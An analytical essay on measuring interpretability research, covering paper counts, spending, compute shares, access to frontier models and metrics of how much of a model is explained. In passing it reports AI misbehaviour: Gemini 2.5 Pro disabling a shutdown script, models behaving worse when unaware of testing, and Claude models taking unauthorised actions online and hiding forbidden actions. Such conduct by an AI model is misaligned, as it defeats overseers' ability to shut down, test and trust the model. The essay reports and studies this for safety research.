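- *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*

Searching titles for "mechanistic interpretability" finds one of these papers. Shortening the term to "interpretab" finds two, and adding "probing" and "attribution graph" finds four. No obvious keyword finds *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, although it is one of the most detailed studies of a model's internal workings. Searching abstracts would find more papers, including many that mention interpretability only in passing. Words such as "probe" and "circuit" also bring in physics and electronics papers.

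A counter can correct for both kinds of error:

number of papers ≈ search results × precision ÷ recall

Precision is the fraction of the search results that are about interpretability, and recall is the fraction of all interpretability papers that the search finds. Suppose a search returns 2,000 papers. The counter reads 100 of them at random and finds that 70 are relevant, so the precision is 70%. To estimate recall, the counter takes 50 interpretability papers from another source, such as a workshop's programme, and checks how many the search found. If it found 25, the recall is 50%, and the estimated total is 2,000 × 0.7 ÷ 0.5, or 2,800 papers. Without this correction, two competent counters could report very different totals because they used different keywords.

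Changes in a label's popularity also distort trends. McAleese found 45 researchers using the "AI governance" tag on Google Scholar in 2022 and more than 300 in 2025, nearly seven times as many. His estimates of non-technical safety staff rose fivefold over the same period, from 100 to 500, but the 2025 estimate covers more organisations. The growth rate he fitted to the 2025 data, about 30% a year, would give only a 2.2-fold increase. Some of the new tags must belong to people who were already doing the work. The label "mechanistic interpretability" could spread in the same way without anyone doing more research.

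Even a perfect paper count would leave out work that companies keep private, and it would give a two-page workshop paper the same weight as a project that took 20 people a year.

### Following the money

It is hard to work out annual spending from funding announcements, such as the $50 million investment in Goodfire. If each of the 29 people in McAleese's count cost $500,000 a year, including computing, the company would spend $14.5 million a year and the investment would last almost three and a half years. Assigning the whole amount to the year of the announcement would exaggerate spending that year and leave nothing for the next two. Goodfire also has to spend some of the money on developing and selling a product. A total for the whole field would count Anthropic's part of the investment twice if it included both what Anthropic paid and what Goodfire later spent.

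Grants and government programmes are also hard to count, because many grants run for several years and a programme for AI safety may cover evaluations and security as well as interpretability. A useful total would need the start and end dates of each grant and a breakdown by subject.

Company accounts would be a better source if they separated the relevant costs. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic publicly filed an S-1, the form in which a company planning to sell shares describes its finances and risks to investors. Reuters had already reviewed a draft, which did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The draft listed total operating expenses of $12.65 billion for 2025, including $7.33 billion (58%) for computing and infrastructure. The public version lists $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure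 in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). These totals include the cost of running Claude for customers, so they are a poor measure of spending on research of any kind.

According to the draft filing, safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 June 2026, according to figures quoted by thezvi. Forty interpretability researchers at a hypothetical $1 million each would cost 0.03% of that. Anthropic has also signed agreements for computing power, chips and data centres worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, so not all of that cash is free to spend. Still, a lack of money for salaries is unlikely to explain any shortfall there. A shortage of computing power or of people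 with the right skills is more plausible.

### Estimating computing power

Anthropic has published one relevant measurement, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing power. In the week of 13 to 20 July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development. For research carried out by AI systems themselves, the share was 12%.

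If the AI-led research is part of the same total, it can have used at most half of the research computing. It devoted 12% of its computing to safety, so if it had used more than half, its safety work alone would have exceeded the overall figure of 6%. If it used a quarter, the remaining research would have devoted 4% of its computing to safety, a third of the AI-led share.

None of this gives a figure for interpretability. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) explains that the safety category combines alignment, interpretability and evaluations. When computing advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, and so describes the safety figures as conservative. This choice could matter a lot for interpretability, since a tool that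 explains a model's mistakes may also help developers make it more capable. If 10% of the computing had served both purposes equally, splitting it evenly between the two categories would have raised the safety share from 6% to 11%.

Turning the percentage into dollars takes more guesswork. Six percent of the $8.95 billion from the filing is $537 million for half a year, but that counts every computer as doing research. If half of the expense went to research and interpretability used between a tenth and a third of the safety share, the result is between $27 million and $90 million. Both assumptions are invented, and the calculation also treats one week in July as typical of the previous six months.

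Even an exact figure would be an imperfect measure of effort. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) points out that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. Interpretability projects also vary greatly in what they need. Training a probe takes little computing power, while training a large set of sparse autoencoders can take a lot.

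A rough calculation shows the difference. Running a neural network takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes about six. Imagine a frontier model that uses 500 billion parameters per token and trained on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations

Researchers want to train a sparse autoencoder with 34 million features, the size that Templeton and colleagues used, on the activations from 10 billion tokens. If each activation pattern has 10,000 numbers, the encoder and decoder together need 2 × 10,000 × 34 million parameters, or 680 billion. The autoencoder is then larger than the part of the model that processes each token. The cost has two parts:

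recording the activations: 2 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁰ = 1 × 10²² operations

training the autoencoder: 6 × (6.8 × 10¹¹) × 10¹⁰ ≈ 4 × 10²² operations

Recording the activations and training the autoencoder together cost less than 0.1% as much as training the model, but this covers only one layer. For a model with 100 layers, researchers could record all the activations in one pass but would have to train 100 autoencoders, which would raise the total to about 7% of the model's training cost. Efficient code would reduce this, because only a few features are active at a time.

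The same team could carry out either project, but one would use 80 times as much computing power as the other. If a developer reports that a rising share of its computing power goes to interpretability, it may have hired more researchers, or the same researchers may be using a method that needs more computing power.

### What developers would have to publish

Four figures from each frontier developer would replace most of the guesswork:

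- **Staff:** the average number of interpretability FTEs over the year, with part-time work counted in proportion. An average prevents a six-week transfer from looking like a permanent team.
- **Spending:** the annual cost of interpretability research, with salaries and computing shown separately. Investments in other companies and grants to outside researchers need their own line so that nobody counts them twice.
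- **Computing power:** the amount that interpretability used over a whole year and its share of all research computing. Work that also serves capability should appear separately, so that readers can decide how to count it.
- **AI-led work:** the part of that computing that AI systems used to do interpretability research themselves. Claude already leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, by the company's own rating, and a headcount leaves its work out.

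Developers would also need to agree on what counts as interpretability. Anthropic acknowledges that companies have no standard method for such measurements. A company that counted every probe in a monitoring system would report far more than one that counted only basic research. Someone outside the company would have to check the numbers. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data and have them monitor measures such as its computing shares, so they could also verify an interpretability count if the company produced one.

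## Finding out which models and questions the work covers

To see where interpretability effort goes, someone has to sort the publications by organisation, model studied and research question. Even an independently checked headcount would not show whether anyone is studying the most capable models, because the staff figures would be the same whether a hundred researchers spent a year on a small model from 2019 or on the newest Claude.

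### Sorting the publications

Company websites sort research by team, which is too coarse to show which models and questions the work covers. In May 2026, Anthropic listed 35 posts from its interpretability team and 50 from its alignment team. These totals don't show which models the posts are about, and either team could produce a project that uses activations to check a model's honesty.

A surveyor therefore has to open each paper and note how old the model was when the study appeared and whether outsiders can download it. The research question is harder to classify. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) discusses a study by the same Google DeepMind team, which found that models track internally whether they know facts about a particular person or thing. The study looks like research into why models make things up, but the team now thinks it mattered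 more as evidence that sparse autoencoders can reveal things researchers weren't looking for, so it belongs with research on methods.

A recent paper on basic science comes from Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who argued in October 2026 that most neurons have one main job after all. He bases this partly on an audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, and calls the audit preliminary, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He also re-examined GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, as Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports. His work and five other projects from 2025 and 2026 sort as follows:

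| Who did the work | Model | Can outsiders download it? | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | What steps lead from a prompt to an answer? |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | Does the model behave worse when it is less aware of being tested? |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | No | Does the model recognise tests without writing that it does? |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | Why does the model sometimes resist being shut down? |
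| Goodfire | Qwen3-32B, GPT-2 XL | Yes | Does each neuron have one main job? |
| Patel and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Yes | Can a language model label circuits automatically? |

In every row with a closed model, the company that owns the model did the research. The three projects on the larger closed models cover narrow safety questions, and two of them are about tests. Only the projects on a lightweight model and on models that anyone can download cover broader questions about how a model computes its answers. None of the six projects is meant to give a general account of how a current frontier model works.

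Six well-known projects can't be used to estimate proportions for the whole field. A surveyor would need a random sample that included OpenAI and university groups, though it could be fairly small. If 15 of 100 randomly chosen papers studied a frontier model, the true share would probably be between 9% and 23%, which is precise enough to rule out half the papers being about frontier models. The surveyor would also have to weight each paper by the number of people who worked on it, since a company's one paper on its newest model may represent more work than ten papers on Gemma.

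### Google DeepMind's change of direction

On 1 December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now works on problems it expects to matter for the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Among these, it prefers problems where experience with model internals gives it an advantage.

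The team measures its progress with what it calls proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for goals concerning future ones. For example, if the goal is to prevent future models from behaving differently when someone tests them, researchers can take a current model that behaves this way and see whether they can suppress the behaviour. They also have to check that the proxy still represents the goal. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do well on an easy benchmark and miss real deception.

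The change is partly because models have become more interesting to study. Some now recognise tests or exploit loopholes in their training, so researchers have real examples of behaviour that was once hypothetical. Anthropic's researchers had recently made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested, which raised its measured rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%. They used a simple technique and did so without understanding most of the model.

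Complete reverse-engineering had disappointed the team. Sparse autoencoders still reconstructed activations with significant errors. When researchers disabled one part of a network, other parts sometimes compensated, so the experiment didn't clearly show what the disabled part did. Models had also begun to act as agents that use software tools over many steps, so researchers had much longer computations to explain. Nanda and colleagues want their work to be useful within about ten years, and they take seriously the possibility that AGI will arrive in two to five.

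The team had also come to distrust its own measures of progress. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer features. The scores improved, but nobody could say how much an improvement mattered. The team learned more from practical tasks, on which simpler methods often did as well or better. It concluded that sparse autoencoders were useful but did not justify the amount of work the field was putting into them.

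This approach can lead an interpretability team away from interpretability. In the shutdown study, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it was notified that the computer would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. White-box methods took a lot of resources on such a large model, so the researchers began by reading its chain of thought, which suggested confusion about which instruction took priority. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown came before everything else, and the model complied every time. The researchers learned something useful about a frontier model without examining its internals, but a count of staff by team would still record the project as interpretability.

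The team still uses probes as monitors that take little compute, and still investigates puzzling behaviour in real models. It also still finds sparse autoencoders helpful when nobody knows what to look for. Researchers may follow their curiosity, but they aim to know within about two weeks whether a direction is working. By the end of the period they set, they should be able to show that their findings help with some task. They develop new methods only after simpler ones have failed.

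The change leaves fewer people to try to explain whole networks or to make sparse autoencoders more accurate for its own sake. Projects on toy models and tiny language models must now meet a higher standard, because these models may have quirks that larger ones lack. Nanda and colleagues call reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and don't think it should stop everywhere. Team members disagree about how much basic science to do. Nanda himself seems pessimistic about the original goal. The podcast host Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, says Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the field probably dead.

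### Anthropic's change of direction

Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly pursued a long-term plan to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now gives more attention to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

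While Google DeepMind's team was largely reacting to the limits of its methods, Lindsey describes growing demand for his team's help. Part of that demand exists because new models are harder to monitor. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When a model writes out less of its reasoning, the people monitoring it have to rely more on its activations.

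Demand for this work has also grown because Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators then want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and what in its situation led to the decision. Lindsey's team has put significant effort into these investigations and into explaining the causes publicly. Lindsey also wants interpretability to help developers anticipate how training will affect a model's alignment.

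The team still does some basic science, particularly on how models think and how they apply what they learned in training to new situations. Some of this work describes models at a coarser level than individual features. Work on the older tools has also continued. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), published in June, included a new type of sparse autoencoder from the company's fellowship programme. But the team's main plan is no longer to break models down completely, so that work presumably gets a smaller share of its time.

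The new schedule is hard to reconcile with Amodei's forecast, which put the "MRI for AI" in 2030 or later. The team now concentrates on the eighteen months after Lindsey's announcement, which end in June 2028, so a project that would contribute to the MRI only in 2030 falls outside that period. The short-term tools may gradually develop into something like an MRI, since a monitor for hidden misbehaviour would be one part of it. If they don't, the company will have moved people away from its own long-term goal.

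Nanda and colleagues also usually want a proxy task to guide a project, while Lindsey's researchers start from an interesting question or odd behaviour and try whatever tools they have until they understand it. Lindsey's researchers use objective tasks mainly to check the result. Nanda and colleagues think Lindsey's team is unusually successful at this exploration but don't expect the approach to suit most researchers. Two companies that both call their work practical may therefore do quite different amounts of open-ended research.

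### Whether the problem is allocation

Research on frontier models can increase without the field growing, if existing researchers move to it. For example, if a field had 200 researchers and 20 of them studied frontier models, doubling the field without changing its priorities would raise that number to 40. Moving 40 of the other researchers to frontier models would raise it to 60.

Nanda and colleagues also expect basic science to be "over-represented relative to its value", because many researchers find it the most appealing kind of work. They therefore argue that the next researcher should usually choose a practical problem. One commenter on their post, who had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open safety problems, wrote that the ambitious approach had dominated for years and that its disappointing outcome was foreseeable.

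An argument about what the next researcher should work on depends on what other researchers are doing, and that has since changed. Much of Anthropic's shift came in the year after Google DeepMind's announcement. If every group sees the same surplus of basic science and leaves it, together they could create a shortage that none of them intended. Nanda and colleagues agree that some of the field should do curiosity-driven work, but nobody is responsible for making sure that enough people do. University researchers may have taken up the work that the companies left, but only a survey of who now studies what could show whether they have.

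Another commenter objected to judging research by its expected practical effects at all. He argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. A third replied that the great majority of progress comes from incremental work. Newton's example is a good reason to keep some basic science, because it shows that an unplanned discovery can be enormously valuable. But it is a poor guide to how much to keep, because it doesn't show how often such research succeeds. People forget the many researchers who made no discoveries.

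Using measurable tasks may also favour the wrong projects. The personal post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* points out that interpretability researchers do the extra work of examining a model's internals, then have to compete with black-box methods that skip it. The projects that survive may be those that beat a benchmark, even if others produced more understanding. Nanda and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that a task can test understanding directly, such as discovering a goal that someone has hidden in a model or predicting which small change to a prompt will stop it from behaving deceptively. But a team can pass many such tests, as it did with Gemini, without learning how the model works in general.

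Some researchers reject the choice between the two approaches. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* responds to Nanda and colleagues and to an essay by the researcher Leo Gao in favour of complete, bottom-up understanding. It agrees with the practical side that research has to be grounded in real behaviour and data, but argues that both positions miss something.

If most neurons have one main job, as Cammarata claims, reverse-engineering would be easier, and the companies would have moved people out of basic science just as it was becoming more promising. Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update" for the field, and thinks Cammarata defines a single job too loosely. He also worries that a neuron with a clear meaning could still contribute to a dangerous plan in combination with others. The commentator thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work important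 but some of the excitement exaggerated. Both Cammarata and Nanda have a stake in the dispute, because Cammarata works for a company that sells interpretability and Nanda leads a team that moved away from the ambitious goal. Cammarata has promised a technical paper, which should give other researchers more to check.

The dispute also tends to merge two separate choices, whether to study practical or basic questions and whether to study frontier or older models. Researchers who move to practical questions often move closer to the frontier as well, because the worrying behaviour appears there. But basic science on current frontier models is the gap in the table, and neither company's announcement promises to fill it. The allocation argument is convincing about the choice of models, but it doesn't show that basic science as a whole can spare more people.

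### Access to the newest models

Most researchers can't do interpretability research on closed models because the parameters and activations stay on the company's computers. Outsiders can pay to send Claude questions and read its answers, but they usually can't train a probe on it or trace its circuits.

Open-weight models are the main alternative. In May 2026 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that they trailed the best closed models by only about four months. Some have a trillion parameters, and Goodfire has already extracted activations from a model of that size, according to IBTimes UK.

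Researchers often use open-weight models that are much older than the newest ones. Alibaba released Qwen3-32B in April 2025, about 18 months before Cammarata published his essay, and GPT-2 XL dates from 2019. In these cases, the choice of model adds far more delay than the four months researchers lose by not having access to closed models.

Cost explains some of these choices. Even at one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory, so a researcher would need 13 processors with 80 gigabytes each just to hold it. Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion parameters, fits into a few gigabytes and runs on a good laptop. Older models may also come with sparse autoencoders that others have already trained. A grant for computing power could therefore bring university researchers closer to the frontier than access to a closed model would.

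The time a study takes adds to the delay. Suppose a researcher starts on the day a leading open-weight model comes out and publishes nine months later. The paper then describes a model whose level of capability closed models had reached 13 months before publication.

### Whether findings carry over to closed models

An open-weight model that matches an older closed model's test scores may still work differently inside, because its developers probably used different training data and may have chosen a different architecture. For example, OpenAI's technique of sending tokens through the same layers several times could require changes to tools that assume tokens pass through each layer only once. How much these differences matter depends on the kind of finding.

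Simple mechanisms seem to carry over fairly well from one model to another. The two-step path from Dallas to Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku has a counterpart in Gemma-2-2B, which is encouraging because the models come from different companies. But this evidence comes from easy geography questions, and an agent's long plan may not have such a clear counterpart in another model.

A method developed on one model may work on another even if the details of the mechanism differ. Nanda and colleagues mention a study in which Hua and colleagues trained an open-source model to be aware of when it is being tested, then studied that awareness. Researchers outside the AI companies can use a model like this to develop a way of suppressing the awareness, and a company can then try the method on its own model. But deliberate training may produce a simpler form of awareness than the one that arises on its own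 in a frontier model. For similar reasons, Nanda and colleagues want especially convincing evidence from projects that use models built for the purpose.

Measurements are the least likely to carry over between models, so each new model has to be measured separately. Monitorability, for example, can change from one model to the next within the same company, as it did with GPT-6 Astra. A figure for an open-weight model is therefore weak evidence of how easy Claude is to monitor.

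Outsiders can partly test whether a result would hold in a closed frontier model by repeating the experiment on open-weight models of increasing size from several developers. If the result disappears somewhere between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, there is little reason to expect it in the closed model. If it appears in all the open models, it is more reasonable to expect it there, though this remains untested.

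A complete test needs the companies' help. Researchers could choose 20 findings from open-weight models and use each to make a prediction about a closed model. The company that owns the closed model would run the experiments on its own computers and publish the scores, so it wouldn't have to share the model's parameters. If 18 predictions held, outside research would be a good guide to frontier models. If only 8 did, much of that research would have to be repeated inside the companies. The company would have to agree beforehand to publish the failed predictions too, and someone would have to confirm that it ran the experiments as agreed.

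### Arrangements for outside researchers

Some outsiders already get more access than the public. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. During the tests, the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute reported what the model had done, and Anthropic's interpretability researchers then helped to investigate why. They were well placed to do so because they had access to the model's internals, but they were also investigating their employer's product.

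Anthropic planned to have METR, the nonprofit that had earlier examined the company's internal data, independently review this and its other incidents. Such a review is more convincing if the reviewers can replay an incident and record the activations themselves. If they receive only the company's analysis, they can check its reasoning but can't find out whether a different probe would have given a different answer.

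Fellowships also let people outside a company's permanent staff contribute to its research. Anthropic's programme, for example, produced the new sparse autoencoder published in June 2026. But a fellowship doesn't guarantee access to the company's newest model, and a fellow who depends on the company for the position is not an independent check on its work.

Amodei made the broadest proposal, calling in November 2026 for a law requiring frontier developers to accept embedded evaluators with "employee-like access". The evaluators would assess whether a company's safety practices and risk controls were adequate, according to Mathur. Employee-like access could mean very different things for interpretability, since an interpretability researcher at the company can record a model's activations but a salesperson presumably can't. The law would have to name activations explicitly for evaluators to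 be able to check the company's white-box results themselves.

Security makes this harder to arrange. Anthropic has moved its most sensitive models into highly restricted computing clusters to protect them from theft, and every additional person with access to the parameters adds risk. But evaluators don't need a copy of the parameters. They could send their code to the company, which would inspect it, run it on the model inside the restricted cluster, and send back the probe's scores or the circuit's description. The company would need to limit how much data left the cluster, and the evaluators would need a way to confirm that their code had run on the right model.

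## Measuring how much of a model has been explained

Researchers with full access to a model still need a way to tell how much of it they understand. Coverage is the share of a model's internal parts or computations that someone has explained. Published figures range from less than 2% to about 90%, mostly because researchers counted different things or used different tests.

### Features found

The most direct measure is a simple fraction:

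coverage = features found ÷ features in the model

Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and that there might be a billion in total, which would mean about 3% had been found. The billion is a guess. Coverage would be 10% if the true number were 300 million and 0.3% if it were 10 billion.

The 30 million figure is also less reliable than it looks, because researchers set the maximum number of features before training an autoencoder. A larger autoencoder may divide the same concept more finely, replacing a single "Texas" feature with separate ones for Texan cities, politics and food. In that example, the count triples without improving anyone's understanding of how the model gets from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues call this division feature splitting and warn that two distinct features may contribute to the same mechanism.

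A model may not have a fixed number of features. A catalogue of features can be complete only if the model's whole computation consists of separate units that each stand for one concept, an assumption that the Alignment Forum essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* examines. Some of Goodfire's research on vision models suggests otherwise. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with the company's technology chief, Dan Balsam, the concept of a rabbit takes up a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another. The number of features in such a space depends on how finely one divides it.

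### Loss recovered

Another measure avoids counting concepts. Researchers replace a layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them and see how well the model still works. They judge this by the model's loss, the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Better predictions give a lower loss. The score is

loss recovered = (loss with activations zeroed − loss with reconstruction) ÷ (loss with activations zeroed − original loss)

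Take a model with a loss of 2.0. Setting one layer's activations to zero raises the loss to 10.0, and using the reconstruction instead gives 2.2:

(10.0 − 2.2) ÷ (10.0 − 2.0) = 7.8 ÷ 8.0 = 97.5%

The score of 97.5% looks excellent mainly because the baseline is so weak. A model with a loss of 10 predicts about as well as picking at random from 22,000 tokens, so almost any sensible reconstruction would beat it. The rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.2 may matter a great deal. If the developer's previous model had a loss of 2.2, the reconstruction has lost all the improvement made since that model.

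An average can also hide damage to a rare skill. Suppose 1% of tokens depend on the model's knowledge of chemistry. The reconstruction destroys that knowledge, raising the loss on those tokens from 1 to 8, and leaves everything else intact. The average loss rises by only 0.07, and the score is 99.1%. Someone studying whether the model could help make a chemical weapon would then have an autoencoder that omits the chemistry knowledge they need to examine.

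The score also doesn't show that anyone can understand the features. Without a penalty for activating many features at once, a large enough autoencoder could copy the activations almost perfectly and score close to 100% without explaining anything. The score therefore means little unless researchers also report how many features are active at a time and how accurate their labels are. A useful control is an autoencoder trained on the activations of an untrained network with random parameters. If this autoencoder scores equally well, the score may reflect patterns that were already in the text.

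### Prompts explained

Circuit tracing has a success rate of its own:

coverage = prompts with a satisfying account ÷ prompts tried

Lindsey and colleagues estimated this at about a quarter for Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025, and said it was difficult to quantify precisely. They were judging how often a tool they had built gave satisfying results on prompts they had tried. The choice of prompts matters a lot. Patel and colleagues' automatic labeller did much better on geography than on arithmetic, so a team could raise its success rate just by including more geography prompts.

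Even when Lindsey and colleagues found a satisfying explanation, it captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Their stand-in model does not reproduce the original's activations exactly, so they add uninterpretable "error nodes" to the graph to represent the difference. They also take as given the model's attention patterns, which determine how it moves information between tokens, so the graph can show what the model did with "Dallas" but not why it drew on that word. If such graphs captured a fifth of the computation on a quarter of prompts, they would explain 5% of the computation overall.

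When the tool finds no sign of a mechanism, it is also hard to tell whether the model lacks it or the tool missed it. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, it sometimes activates features for the final word before it starts the line. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may not have been planning ahead, or it may have been planning with features that the tool missed, and the graph looks the same either way.

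Testing a graph on the original model is useful, but it is a weaker check than it appears. In some of these experiments, the researchers hold the activations in the earlier layers at chosen values, which guarantees that the graph's predictions about direct effects within those layers come true. They therefore give most weight to changes in what the model writes. A stricter way to measure the success rate would be to choose a random sample of real prompts in advance and have someone outside the team predict from each graph how an intervention would change the answer. Repeating this on each new model would show whether coverage was rising or falling.

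### Neurons with one main job

By far the highest figure comes from Cammarata, who went back to counting neurons. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and each sign is a pole. The measure is

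coverage = neuron poles with one main job ÷ neuron poles examined

Counting clean poles can give a higher figure than counting clean neurons. If 90% of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have two clean poles. Even a neuron with two clean poles could have two different functions.

Cammarata is arguing against a view he helped create. In 2019, he and Chris Olah were studying InceptionV1, an image-recognition model, and found what looked like a car feature spread across unrelated dog neurons. This became the original example of superposition, the packing of unrelated concepts into the same neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) later developed the idea into a detailed theory. Cammarata now thinks he and Olah misread the example. Nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons to recover the car,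 and he knows of no other published circuit that fits the theory.

Cammarata reinterprets the most famous example of a muddled neuron in a similar way. The neuron responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which he says share a V shape. It also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*. He revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

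He proposes "recursive generalization" instead of superposition: a neuron first responds to one pattern, then to related ones as training continues. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to detect "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think the combination was arbitrary.

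Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1, an image model. Researchers who first studied it found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the architecture, kept the size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Superposition predicts that neurons in a small network will combine unrelated things. In his smaller networks, they instead covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, and in larger ones they split into specific cars. These experiments test what makes neurons hard to interpret, but only in an image model, and the case for language models depends more on the audit.

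### From 2% to 90%

It is tempting to compare the 90% with an earlier result of about 2%. In 2023, Cammarata's own project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. But the two figures come from different models and different tests. A third figure, which Hindustan Times reports, comes closer to a fair comparison:

| Year | Model | Sample | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
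| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A short explanation accounts for more than half of the variance in the neuron's activations | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | 500 random neurons | The neuron has one main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles, preliminary audit | The pole has one main job | About 90% |

Both GPT-2 XL results are for the same network, so most of the rise comes from changes in the tools and the test, not from newer models being cleaner. Sampling error can't explain the rise either, because with a random sample of 500 it could move the 70% by only about four points either way.

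A neuron can pass the new test and fail the old one. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages, steam engines and technology of the period. A judge who looks at its strongest activations would say it has one main function. But someone who predicted all its activations from the explanation "the Titanic" would miss the weak ones, and could easily account for less than half of the variance. The new test is easier and leaves more to the judge, who only has to decide whether a set of texts belongs together rather than predict activations.

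Cammarata acknowledges in a footnote that the share varies with how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing. He included a number because early readers felt lost without one, but he advises against relying on it too heavily. The footnote also shows how a poor tool can make a neuron's jobs seem less related than they are. Some of the Titanic neuron's "unrelated jobs" turned out to be predictions that the next word would be "boat", which the tool had missed because it analyzed only the preceding text.

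### The reaction

An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that the essay "may be remembered as a major moment in scientific history". The excitement is understandable, because if neurons are meaningful by themselves, researchers can study a model directly, without training a second network that imitates it imperfectly. That would remove much of the error in the previous measures.

Nanda, by contrast, still sees more than one meaning in several of the essay's neurons, according to IBTimes UK. Hindustan Times illustrates his worry about combinations with a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a representation of socks. The example is far-fetched, but the number of combinations is a real difficulty. A model with a million neurons has a million descriptions to write and about 500 billion pairs of neurons, not counting larger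 groups.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to only a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, though some had unrelated roles.

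The paper also tests whether descriptions of neurons predict anything, which the essay's 90% does not. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description. A second model, given only the description, could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description:

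share recovered = damage repaired by the predicted activations ÷ most damage that such a replacement could repair

The result was 73%. This is better evidence than a judgement that some texts belong together, since a vague description would do badly. But the 95% is easier to reach when the comparison text is random. A description like "the Titanic" easily separates shipwrecks from recipes, and a harder test would use stories about other ships. Neurons that rarely fire pose another problem. If a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time both on passages that activate it and on passages that don't, the judge will flag about 5,090 of 100,000 passages, and only 95 of those will activate the neuron.

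### Whether larger models are easier to explain

Cammarata says he found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, which would be good news for research on frontier models. The technical paper's sparsity figures come from only one model, so they can't show what happens as models grow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 28 November 2026) reported a test of 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, it found the smallest share of neurons that could be left on without raising the loss by more than Goodfire's 2.9%.

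In all four families of ordinary, single-network models, the share of neurons needed to explain a token fell as the models grew, but the number needed rose because the larger models have so many more neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000. In the other three families, the number increased 1.4-fold to sixfold. Percentages alone would therefore make larger models look simpler, even though a researcher would have up to 20 times as many neurons to explain per token.

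The number of neurons is the more useful measure for judging whether understanding is keeping pace with capability, because it better reflects the amount of work required. At one minute per neuron, a person would need more than two working years to read the 286,000 involved in a single token. AI agents could do much of this, and each description would apply to many tokens, so the work is not hopeless, but it grows with the size of the model.

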